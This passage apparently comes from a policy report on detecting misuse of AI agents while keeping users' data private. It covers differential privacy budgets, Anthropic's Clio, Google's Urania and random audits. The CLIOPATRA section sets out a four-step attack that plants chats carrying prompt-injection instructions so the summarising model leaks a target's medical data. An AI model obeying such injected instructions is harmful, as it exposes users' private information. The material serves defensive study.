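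*LDP-IDS* (2022) describes two established ways to use this budget more efficiently. Both set aside part of it to check whether the figure has changed much since it was last published. If it hasn't, they repeat the old figure and save the share meant for publishing a new one. One of them, budget absorption, lets a later release use the unspent shares. If a category has been quiet for nine days, the tenth release can use ten shares, which gives it a tenth of the noise it would have with one. This makes the figure for the first day of a surge more accurate, but the provider may then have little budget left to show how the surge develops.

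*Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) lets users choose their own windows and limits. Ordinary users might welcome this, but an attacker could choose the strongest protection.

Privacy guarantees can also weaken as data ages, so that yesterday's event has stronger protection than last year's. In one version described in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024), the permitted privacy loss grows roughly with the logarithm of an event's age, which allows more accurate running totals than a permanent guarantee does. The paper argues that a visit to a place or website a minute ago may be more sensitive than one last week. That is reasonable for someone's location, but a conversation with an agent about an illness or a political party may remain sensitive for decades.

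### How real systems refresh their budgets

Several large systems start each day with a new privacy budget. Apple did so when it began collecting data from Macs with differential privacy in 2016. Apple had not published its settings, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each piece of data had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but a Mac could use a total epsilon of up to 16 every day across four kinds of data, including emojis and new words.

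Google's COVID-19 mobility reports showed health officials how visits to shops, parks and workplaces had changed. Their stated privacy guarantee covered each user's data for a single day. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) gives epsilons of 1.76 for visits to public places, 0.44 for time at home and 0.44 for workplaces, a total of 2.64 a day.

Google Shopping uses the tree-based system to count views of product pages, and it also limits its guarantee to a day. Google Trends instead gives each combination of a user and a search query its own budget. The table shows the largest total loss for one person that composition allows:

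| System | What one budget covers | Epsilon | Upper limit for a person's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's collection from Macs, as Tang and colleagues found it | One user's day, four kinds of data | 16 | 5,840 |
| Google's mobility reports | One user's day | 2.64 | 964 |
| Google Shopping | One user's day | 1 for the counts, plus the cost of selecting pages | 365 for the counts alone |
| Google Trends | One user's use of one query | 2 | 2 for each different query |

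An epsilon of 16 already lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of almost nine million. Over a year, epsilon reaches 365 or more, and each further year adds as much again, so the formal guarantee for a full year of someone's data offers no meaningful protection. The guarantee for a single day still holds, so someone who reads every mobility report ever published can't tell with any confidence whether a particular user went to a park on a particular Tuesday. The risk is that small traces of the same habit accumulate across reports, as with the agent that handles an illness every day.

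Andersson and colleagues call refreshing the privacy budget "very problematic" because it multiplies the worst-case loss by the number of refreshes, for example when old data is reused. A provider can avoid reusing data by including each run in only one budget period, but the loss still accumulates for a user who does the same thing in every period. An AI provider that announces "an epsilon of 1" should therefore say whether it covers a run, a day, a year or the life of the account.

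### Speed and noise in a surge

The choice of guarantee also determines how quickly a government can notice a surge. Suppose a provider publishes one count per interval for a year, and each user can add at most 1 to each count. The table uses the same 5% chance of a false alarm during the year and 99% chance of detection:

| Interval | People needed per interval if the unit is one run | People needed per interval if the unit is one user's year | Average per day for one user's year |
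|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 15 | 134,000 | 3.2 million |
| Day | 12 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Week | 10 | 530 | 75 |
| Month | 9 | 104 | 3.4 |

If the guarantee protects only single runs, publishing more often uses little extra privacy budget. The Shopping system, for example, updates its counts with a delay of about 20 minutes, although its guarantee protects a user's day of activity. The mobility reports were about two days old when they appeared.

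If the guarantee covers a user's year, publishing weekly or monthly instead of daily adds much less noise to each count. Suppose 100 different people a day start using agents to attack hospitals. Daily counts would almost certainly miss them, but the count for a full week would include 700 of them and trigger the alarm. If the surge began midweek, the first weekly count might be too low to trigger it, and the government might have to wait for the second. A surge of ten people a day would show up only in the monthly count. An attack that lasted one afternoon would be over before the weekly or monthly count came out.

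The sparse vector technique avoids much of this delay because it can check daily, weekly and monthly counts against the same secret threshold. This takes 429 comparisons a year instead of 365, which barely changes the threshold. About 29 people in any day, week or month would then be enough, so the government would probably notice 100 people a day on the first day, ten a day by the end of the first full week, and one a day after about a month.

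All these figures assume a classifier that never flags a harmless run. In the earlier example, the daily number of false flags had a standard deviation of 316. If each flag came from a different user, the daily noise needed for a year of user-level privacy, with a standard deviation of 516, would nearly double the variation in the count. In weekly counts, the standard deviation would be about 836 for the false flags and only 74 for the privacy noise, so a government watching such a category would gain more from a better classifier than from a weaker privacy guarantee.

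## How private and how informative real usage summaries have been

The calculations so far concern counts, but a government that wants to learn about new uses of AI agents also needs descriptions of those uses. The best-documented system for producing such descriptions is Anthropic's Clio, which relies on layers of informal safeguards instead of a mathematical guarantee. In 2026, outside researchers used the system, tried to re-identify people from its output, and attacked a copy of it. Google has built an alternative that uses differential privacy at every step.

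### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. A Stanford lab studied how people work with AI, an Oxford lab studied how they feel while using it, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford and Oxford studies used conversations from the Claude chatbot, and the METR study used conversations from Claude Code.

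None of the researchers saw a conversation. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample, and the researchers received the resulting categories and their sizes. The Stanford group received 891 clusters, each with a description and a breakdown by the study's other questions (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*).

That was enough to reveal broad patterns. For example, 56% of the conversations that the group could assess involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or carried high stakes. But the most detailed breakdown of what users asked for had only 185 clusters, with an average of about 1,350 conversations each, so a single dangerous conversation would go unnoticed.

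The pilot was also slow. Anthropic's own analysts spend several weeks refining their questions after seeing results. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They started working with Anthropic in February, and the conversations dated from April and May. Anthropic released the data in August, and Stanford's finished paper appeared in November. This pace is acceptable for social research, but an attack by AI agents could end months before anyone read about it.

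### Questions that misled the tool

The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset, instead of refining them on Claude data. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, which explains the misleading categories mentioned earlier.

The Stanford tests were also small. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand. Claude's labels initially matched theirs 56% of the time, and they then reworded the questions until the labels matched on all ten. The team measured this agreement on the same conversations it had used to improve the wording, and even ten correct answers on fresh conversations would be consistent with an error rate of about 25%.

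Anthropic discarded all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. It also warns that Claude tends to describe minor problems in severe terms. For example, Claude may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence".

Clio's published accuracy figures, including the 94% from 2024, come from sorting conversations by topic. Anthropic did not validate Clio on questions about how the AI behaved, and it tells researchers not to cite the figures for such questions. A government that wanted to know whether agents were ignoring instructions or hiding mistakes would therefore need new tests of Clio's accuracy on those questions.

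### Clusters that described misuse

Some clusters described people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's practice is to pass aggregate data about such clusters to its safety staff. It also shared most of them with the researchers, because it thinks the public should know about misuse. It removed or edited those that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why:

| Study | Share of open-ended clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations affected |
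|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford, excluding the discarded question | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Shao and colleagues instead write that Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, which would cover every kind of misuse. Anyone estimating misuse from the Stanford data needs to know which description is right, because most of the misuse is still there if Anthropic's is correct, but much of it may be missing if Stanford's is.

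A government would especially want to hear about new ways to get around safeguards. Publishing these methods would help attackers, so a provider would have to report them confidentially.

### The Imperial College audit

Before releasing the data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break its privacy protections. The testers had two weeks, the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request. They acted as a competent outsider who can use any public information and the best AI models. Success would have meant, for example, showing that a particular person had discussed their bankruptcy with Claude.

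They could not re-identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies.

The audit is good evidence that a curious reader of the published clusters would learn little about any individual. It did not test what an attacker could learn by adding conversations to the data beforehand.

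### What a higher threshold hides

Small clusters tend to be numerous but together contain few conversations, so suppressing clusters below a minimum size can remove many topics while hiding little of the traffic. For example, in *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations and had software describe each cluster by quoting from it. Planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting contact details stopped every measured leak, but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

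The threshold removed 22 clusters, or 41% of the total. Those clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings and, since Mehta had planted the strings at random, probably about 7% of the conversations. Clio does not quote users, so the leak rate is weak evidence about it, but its thresholds also remove small clusters.

Sampling increases the amount of misuse that a minimum user count hides. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations and the minimum is 50 users, a new kind of misuse would have to occur in about 20,000 conversations, each from a different user, to reach that minimum in the sample. If the minimum were 500 users, it would have to occur in about 200,000. A provider could avoid this added loss by analysing all its traffic, at a higher cost.

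Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a rare activity may appear only within a mixed group. Each conversation belongs to just one cluster, although about 10% of Claude chats cover several topics. An agent that spent most of a long run fixing software and a few minutes stealing passwords might be counted only as software work.

A threshold does not always hide a small group either. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of the 100 conversations in a cluster show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. If the table omits the "high" category, a reader can still work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy violation only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

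### The CLIOPATRA attack

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that an attacker could turn the suppression threshold into a way of finding someone. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease they discussed with an AI assistant. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker opens accounts and plants chats that resemble the one the target probably had. If a cluster needs 50 chats, the attacker plants 49.
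2. Clio groups similar chats. If the target's chat joins the planted ones, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes it. Otherwise, Clio drops the cluster.
3. The planted chats contain hidden instructions to the AI model that writes the description, telling it to include the medical history. This technique is called prompt injection.
4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known facts and reads off the disease.

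The team attacked its own copy of Clio instead of the live system. It mixed artificial medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and tried to extract the disease from 100 targets, one at a time. The attacker could decline to answer when no published cluster matched. The results depended heavily on which AI models ran the copy:

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of answers that were correct |
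|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

An AI model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of the targets. The attacker's main advantage over guessing was therefore knowing which answers were right.

The 65% figure comes from Qwen models, which Anthropic did not design Clio's instructions for. The Claude version used Claude Haiku 3, a 2024 model, to read the chats, and a newer model might leave out more private details.

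The attack also became less effective as the dataset grew, because the planted chats were less likely to be grouped with the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers it gave were still always correct. Annamalai and colleagues did not test millions of chats, the scale at which a large provider would work.

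Clio's last safeguard, an AI model that checks the descriptions for private information, did not help. It rejected none of 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, often because they contained no names and the symptoms were common. In another test, the attack extracted secret access keys, which coding agents often handle, from 56 of 100 artificial programming chats.

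### Whether planting conversations is practical

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or which questions the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

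Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this defence, because outside researchers know the design of their study in advance and they or their acquaintances could plant chats. The Imperial College audit did not consider such an attacker. Annamalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious users already send huge numbers of conversations. They designed a version of the attack to get past human reviewers by making the description look like a harmless request for help with a paper.

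Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best protection. If a study samples one conversation in 400, an attacker can plant 400 times as many chats to compensate, but each of the target's conversations still has only a 1-in-400 chance of being sampled.

A permanent warning system would lose much of this protection. It would probably run the same queries on a regular schedule, and it would have to process most of the traffic to detect rare misuse. An attacker would then know when to plant chats and could expect the target's conversation to be included. Raising the threshold would mean the attacker needed more accounts, but it wouldn't change the method.

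The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues in *Research highlight* that companies very easily convince themselves that improvised protections work. He adds that Clio may not have needed differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has now published the clusters from all three studies.

### Urania, a version with a guarantee

Google researchers have shown that a similar system can have a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, replaced each of Clio's informal protections with a differentially private step:

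| Task | Clio | Urania |
|---|---|---|
| Group similar conversations | Ordinary clustering | Clustering with noise, so that no conversation has much effect on the centre points |
| Drop small clusters | Compares the exact size with a minimum | Compares a noisy size with a minimum |
| Describe a cluster | An AI model reads summaries of conversations | An AI model reads only the cluster's most common keywords, chosen from noisy counts |
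| Check for private details | An AI model reads the description | No check needed for the guarantee |

Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords from a list of about 200. The model that writes the description receives no text written by users, so a planted chat can't give it hidden instructions. The guarantee covers the description because of a property called post-processing, which means that a program using only a differentially private result can't reveal more about the data than that result allows.

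Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio, since Anthropic had not released the original software. They ran both on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's output. The total epsilon below adds up the amounts used for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list:

| Total epsilon | Most that one conversation can change a result's probability, ignoring delta | Topics that survive |
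|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150-fold | 8% |
| 8 | 3,000-fold | 27% |
| 14 | 1.2 million-fold | 46% |
| 17 | 24 million-fold | 72% |
| No privacy noise | No limit | 91% |

Only 8% of the topics remained at an epsilon of 5, even though that setting gives much weaker privacy than the epsilon of 1 in the earlier examples. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to their clustering method, which placed many centre points far from any conversations, so a better method might preserve more topics.

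An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that relying on common keywords can make a description more concise and focused. But when the same kind of judge rated the two systems separately, both scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average. Urania's descriptions could be too vague to use. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Such vagueness would make a warning system of little use if, for example, it reported "attacks on hospital networks" as "computer networking".

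### How much protection the guarantee gave

Liu and colleagues tested privacy by trying to tell whether one sensitive conversation was among 100 artificial ones. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu call Urania's protection significantly stronger, but the attack barely worked even against the unprotected simplified Clio, so the test can't show much about how well Urania protects conversations.

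Annamalai and colleagues ran CLIOPATRA, a tougher test, against a version of Urania whose keywords were the possible diseases, which made the attacker's job as easy as possible. With an epsilon of 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the AI model, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. Noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer be certain. With an epsilon of 50, 58% to 100% of the answers were correct.

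An epsilon of 25 provides almost no formal privacy guarantee, so this protection came more from how Urania works in practice. Urania's design could therefore provide some privacy even at a setting weak enough to preserve most topics, but a provider should not describe the result as a strong guarantee.

Urania's guarantee also covers single conversations, not users. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes fixing this by combining everything a user contributes and capping it before adding noise. *CALLIOPE* (2026) describes a successor to Urania that does not need embeddings, but it still protects single conversations and works on fixed batches. How to update its topics as new conversations arrive, without using up the privacy budget, is still unsolved.

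Long agent runs may be especially hard to describe privately. *SHIP* (2026) describes a conversation that covered five subjects. At an epsilon of 10, the system released only one of them, "programming". The same system recovered all three subjects of a shorter conversation.

Google has nevertheless used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Nano Banana model. Viral trends suit the method well because many people take part in them.

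### Detail at the price of a guarantee

Systems like Clio gain detail by giving up a privacy guarantee. They can recognise a specific activity and describe it clearly enough for an analyst to act on, whereas Urania lost most topics at every privacy setting except the weakest.

This advantage does not come from the size limit, because in the earlier calculations a differentially private count with an epsilon of 1 would almost certainly reveal a new category with 20 contributors, while a Clio-style minimum of 50 would hide it. Differential privacy loses more information when software has to discover and describe the category. If Anthropic raises its minimums substantially, its published summaries will omit more small groups and still have no formal privacy guarantee.

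A provider's authorised staff could use the safety version of Clio to define a new kind of misuse. The provider could then count cases of it with a classifier and publish the count with noise added. Staff could still investigate the details, and the published numbers would have a privacy guarantee, though the new category's name would not.

Even without a privacy guarantee, summaries can't reliably reveal a single event. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio "is not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". They also warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent, so a government should not treat harmless-looking clusters as evidence that nobody is planning an attack.

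## What random audits can and cannot find

A random audit can reveal new kinds of misuse, but the auditor reads only a small share of the runs. The rarer the misuse, the larger that share must be for the audit to be likely to find it.

### The chance of picking a dangerous run

If a fraction *p* of all runs is dangerous, a randomly chosen run is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* runs in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one dangerous run is

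1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*).

In the earlier example, ten runs in 100 million were dangerous, or one in 10 million. A random sample of 250,000 runs, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot, would contain 0.025 dangerous runs on average and have a 2.5% chance of containing any. A 95% chance requires an average of about 3 dangerous runs per sample, which takes a sample of about 30 million runs.

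| Share of runs that are dangerous | Dangerous runs per 100 million | Chance that a sample of 250,000 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 92% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 22% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 2.5% | 30 million |

By the same formula, if *n* randomly chosen runs include no dangerous ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate such a sample would occur less than 5% of the time. This is called the rule of three. For a sample of 250,000 runs, the limit is about 1 in 83,000. At 100 million runs a day, there could still be up to about 1,200 dangerous runs daily.

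These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every dangerous run. If the auditor recognises only half, a sample of 250,000 runs has a 1.2% chance of revealing one, and finding none rules out only rates above about 1 in 42,000. The sample needed for a 95% chance doubles to 60 million. An auditor who wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would also report about 250 false cases from the 250,000 runs, which probably include no dangerous ones.

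Auditors also learn nothing from a clean sample about runs they could not have picked. Anthropic drew the Claude Code sample for its pilot only from consumer users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone planning an attack could refuse, which would keep their runs out of the sample however large it was.

Researchers can sometimes forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query leads a model to do something dangerous, such as help with chemical synthesis. The highest probability found rises predictably with the number of queries, so researchers can forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This method helps predict a model's own failures, but it would not reveal that a new group of attackers had started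 asking different questions.

### Sampling runs, accounts or steps

Two audits that read the same number of runs can have very different chances of finding an attacker. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 dangerous runs from one account. An auditor who picks 0.1% of all runs at random has a 63% chance of picking at least one dangerous run (1 − 0.999^1,000). An auditor who picks 0.1% of accounts at random and reads all their runs has only a 0.1% chance of picking the attacker's account. Each auditor sees one of the 1,000 runs on average, but the second almost always sees none and very rarely sees all of them.

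Sampling accounts has an advantage when the runs look harmless separately but suspicious together, but that advantage must be large to make up for the lower chance of picking the account. If an auditor could recognise only 1% of the dangerous runs when reading them one at a time, sampling runs would still expose the account about 1% of the time, ten times as often as sampling accounts.

The sampling unit also affects what a percentage means. In 2026, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If 1% of those sessions were dangerous, the 4,000 dangerous sessions could come from 4,000 people with one each or from 40 people with 100 each, and a government would respond very differently in each case.

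Sampling single steps rather than whole runs is usually a mistake. For example, an agent might collect the email addresses of a company's staff, copy its login page and send a message to everyone on the list. Each step could be legitimate, but together they look like an attempt to steal passwords. An auditor who reads a random 1% of all steps has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing all three, while one who reads a random 1% of runs from start to finish has a 1% chance, for about the same amount of reading.

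A reasonable compromise is to pick runs at random, read each one in full, and look at the rest of an account's activity only if its sampled run seems dangerous. This needs a record of which account made each run, though the auditor doesn't have to know the owner's name.

### Reading more where the risk seems higher

An auditor can find more dangerous runs by using a risk score to decide where to look. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the runs into groups, called strata, and picks at random within each. Suppose a classifier puts 1 million of the 100 million runs in a high-risk group, and the auditor can read 250,000. The table shows the chance of picking at least one of the ten dangerous runs:

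| How the auditor divides the sample | Nine of the ten are in the high-risk group | None of the ten is in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all runs | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 200,000 high-risk runs and 50,000 others | 87% | 0.5% |
| High-risk runs only | 92% | 0% |

A good risk score makes the audit about 35 times as likely to succeed, but a score that overlooks a new kind of attack makes it worse than plain random sampling. If the auditor reads only the runs the score rates as high-risk, the audit cannot reveal that the score misses these attacks. Reading 50,000 other runs as well helps only a little, because even if none of them are dangerous, the rest of the traffic could still contain about 5,900 dangerous runs.

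To estimate the total number of dangerous runs, the auditor has to correct for reading a larger share of some groups than others. In the second row, they read one in five high-risk runs, so each dangerous run they find there counts as five. They read only one in 1,980 of the other runs, so each dangerous run they find there counts as 1,980. Over many audits, the weighted counts average out to the true total, however accurate the score is.

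*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies this principle to checking AI outputs, using the model's stated confidence as the score. The confidence only divides the outputs into groups, and the random sampling and the weights make the estimate valid. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score only to select online content, which a language model then labels.

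An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a single audit. If nine of the ten dangerous runs are in the high-risk group, the auditor will almost always miss the tenth and estimate a total of about nine. About once in 2,000 audits, they will find it and estimate about 2,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of language models. When the sampling method covered failures poorly, the weighted estimates were far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure appeared in the sample.

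Unequal weights also make an audit less precise on questions unrelated to the risk score. Leslie Kish's standard formula estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For this audit, the result is about 51,000, so the 250,000 runs would be about as informative on those questions as a plain random sample a fifth of the size.

If an AI model reads the audited records, its error rates may differ between groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates them separately for each group because a single average can hide poor performance on the hardest cases. In an audit of agents, the hardest cases would probably include legitimate security tests that closely resemble attacks.

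### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

Nuclear inspectors have used random sampling for decades to check whether a country has diverted material that could go into a weapon. The IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency) starts with the amount it wants to detect, which it calls a significant quantity. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The sample size for a group of similar items is

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

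where *N* is the number of items, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of items someone would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. The agency commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%.

Suppose a store holds 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. Someone who wanted 8 kg would have to empty four of them. The table compares this with a day of 100 million agent runs:

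| Planned detection probability | Containers to check if 4 of 500 are empty | Runs to read if 10 are dangerous | Runs to read if 1 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 | 2.2 million | 20 million |
| 50% | 80 | 6.7 million | 50 million |
| 90% | 219 | 21 million | 90 million |

Sampling works for the store because there are few containers and a thief has to empty several of them. If one run is enough to cause a catastrophe, *D* is 1, and an auditor who wants a 90% chance of finding that run has to read 90% of all runs.

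A thief could also take a little from many containers, which leaves more evidence but makes each loss harder to measure. The IAEA therefore distinguishes between the probability of selecting an altered item and the probability of identifying it as altered, and uses quick measurements on part of its sample and more precise ones on the rest. Similarly, a quick reading might be enough to identify an agent run that is openly criminal throughout, but finding a few harmful steps among hundreds of ordinary ones takes a careful reading.

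According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed numerical values for the stated goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Imprecise measurements can make the actual probability of detection lower than planned.

Nuclear inspectors usually have some time to act. The IAEA estimates that making finished weapon components takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium, and it uses these estimates to decide how often to inspect. An AI agent may finish an attack within hours, so an audit will often find it only afterwards.

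The IAEA's methods for unannounced checks would be easier to copy. Operators of some fuel fabrication plants submit their operating data almost as soon as they have it, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates, so the operators can't easily adjust the records to suit an inspection. An AI provider could likewise commit to a complete list of the day's runs before learning which ones the auditor will read. The evidence must still exist when the auditor arrives, so a provider with zero data retention would have to let the auditor's software read the selected runs while it processes them.

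### What random tax audits miss

The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of individual tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It groups the returns by characteristics such as income and self-employment, then picks at random within each group. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the annual sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 4,000 for 2021.

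Samples this small can be informative because misreporting is common. Based on the 2014 and 2015 audits, GAO estimates that about 65% of people with income from their own unincorporated business underreported it. A sample of 4,000 returns would have only a 0.04% chance of including something that occurs once in 10 million.

Even trained examiners miss a great deal. From its audits for 2014–2016, the IRS calculated that individuals underreported their income tax by $145 billion a year. It then compared its examiners' results, estimated what the best examiner would have found on every return, and raised the figure to $278 billion. It therefore does not seem especially pessimistic to assume that an auditor will recognise only half of dangerous runs.

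Comparing examiners will not reveal a trick that all of them miss, and if some wrongly report violations, the correction may add more false ones. When the IRS had two groups of examiners review returns with incomes above $30 million, the groups generally identified different potential problems. A government could similarly give the same agent runs to two auditors. GAO reports that by July 2025 the IRS was working with an outside group on a new way to estimate what its audits miss.

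The IRS now uses AI to choose its sample in two parts. For 2021, it picked 1,500 returns at random from groups based partly on how much they might reveal about new kinds of misreporting, and another 2,500 because its models predicted large tax changes. Every return had a chance of selection, which limits the risk of a blind spot, but sparse coverage makes some estimates less reliable. The number of sampled returns that claimed a tax credit for low earners has fallen from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500.

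Tax audits are also far too slow for early warning. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projection for 2022 still relied on those audits and that the 2025 update was late. AI models could read agent runs much faster than people audit tax returns, but somebody would still have to investigate the serious cases.

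An auditor who reads a record may not be able to tell whether wrongdoing was deliberate. The IRS lacks the data to separate most tax evasion from honest mistakes, and GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates annual losses from fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion. Similarly, an auditor who finds an agent breaking into a server may not know whether its user requested the attack or the agent malfunctioned.

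### Privacy for everyone except the people in the sample

Sampling strengthens differential privacy because a published result can reveal nothing about people who were not in the sample. With an epsilon of 1, one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e, or 2.718. If the provider picks each record with a probability of 1%, the record has no effect 99% of the time, so the average factor is at most

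0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.718 = 1.017.

The natural logarithm of 1.017 is about 0.017, so the epsilon falls from 1 to 0.017. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, give the general formula. If the sampling probability is *η*, the new epsilon is

ε′ = ln(1 + *η*(e^ε − 1)).

Sampling improves privacy much less when the original guarantee is weak. Sampling 1% of records reduces an epsilon of 10 only to 5.4. The sample must also remain secret, because anyone who knows that a person was in it can learn as much about them as the original epsilon allows. To estimate a total, the provider must multiply the sampled count by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100. At an epsilon of 1, the noise's standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 141.

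The auditor still reads the sampled runs without any noise. A 1% audit exposes each run in full with probability 0.01, so its delta with respect to the auditor is 0.01, far above the usual recommendation.

If an auditor reads 250,000 of 100 million runs every day, an ordinary user who runs an agent once a day has a 60% chance of having at least one run read within a year. Risk-weighted sampling shifts much of this exposure to people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. In the earlier example, the auditor read 20% of high-risk runs, so a security researcher with ten runs in that group would have an 89% chance of having at least one read.

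An AI model in sealed hardware could read the sampled runs first and show a person only the ones it flags. This would keep most of the sample private, but the human auditor would no longer notice anything the model missed.

### Common misuse and false reports

Random audits measure common activity accurately. If 1% of runs involve fraud, a sample of 250,000 runs will usually give an estimate between 0.96% and 1.04%. The estimate depends on the auditor's judgement but, unlike a classifier's count, does not depend on a classifier catching the same share of cases every month.

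Random audits can show when a classifier is misleading. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) compared a classifier that was inexpensive to run with a language model that labelled a sample of what users saw in an online recommendation system. The two methods nearly agreed on how common one category of content was, at 3.8% and 3.6%. But after the company filtered out more of that content, the classifier showed a drop of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 0.70 in the sample. A warning system that tracks changes could make the same error even if its classifier measured the usual level accurately.

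Checking how many rare cases a classifier misses is much harder. Suppose a provider handles 100 million runs a day, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones. It misses one every ten days on average, so about one unflagged run in a billion is dangerous. An auditor would have to read about 3 billion randomly chosen unflagged runs for a 95% chance of finding one. The provider would instead have to test its classifier with artificial attacks, which may not resemble real ones.

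An auditor can also catch a provider that reports false figures, if the lie is large enough. Suppose a provider with 100 million runs a day reports ten dangerous ones. If there are really 100,000, a random sample of 250,000 runs will contain about 250 dangerous ones, and the auditor will know the report is wrong. If there are really 100, the sample has only a 22% chance of containing even one.

The provider could also leave runs off the list from which the auditor picks. The IAEA faces a similar problem with undeclared nuclear activity. Among other checks, it measures a research reactor's thermal power to see whether the operator has used it to irradiate undeclared material. An AI auditor could compare the listed runs with customers' bills and the provider's computer use to see whether many are missing.

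### Catching repeat offenders

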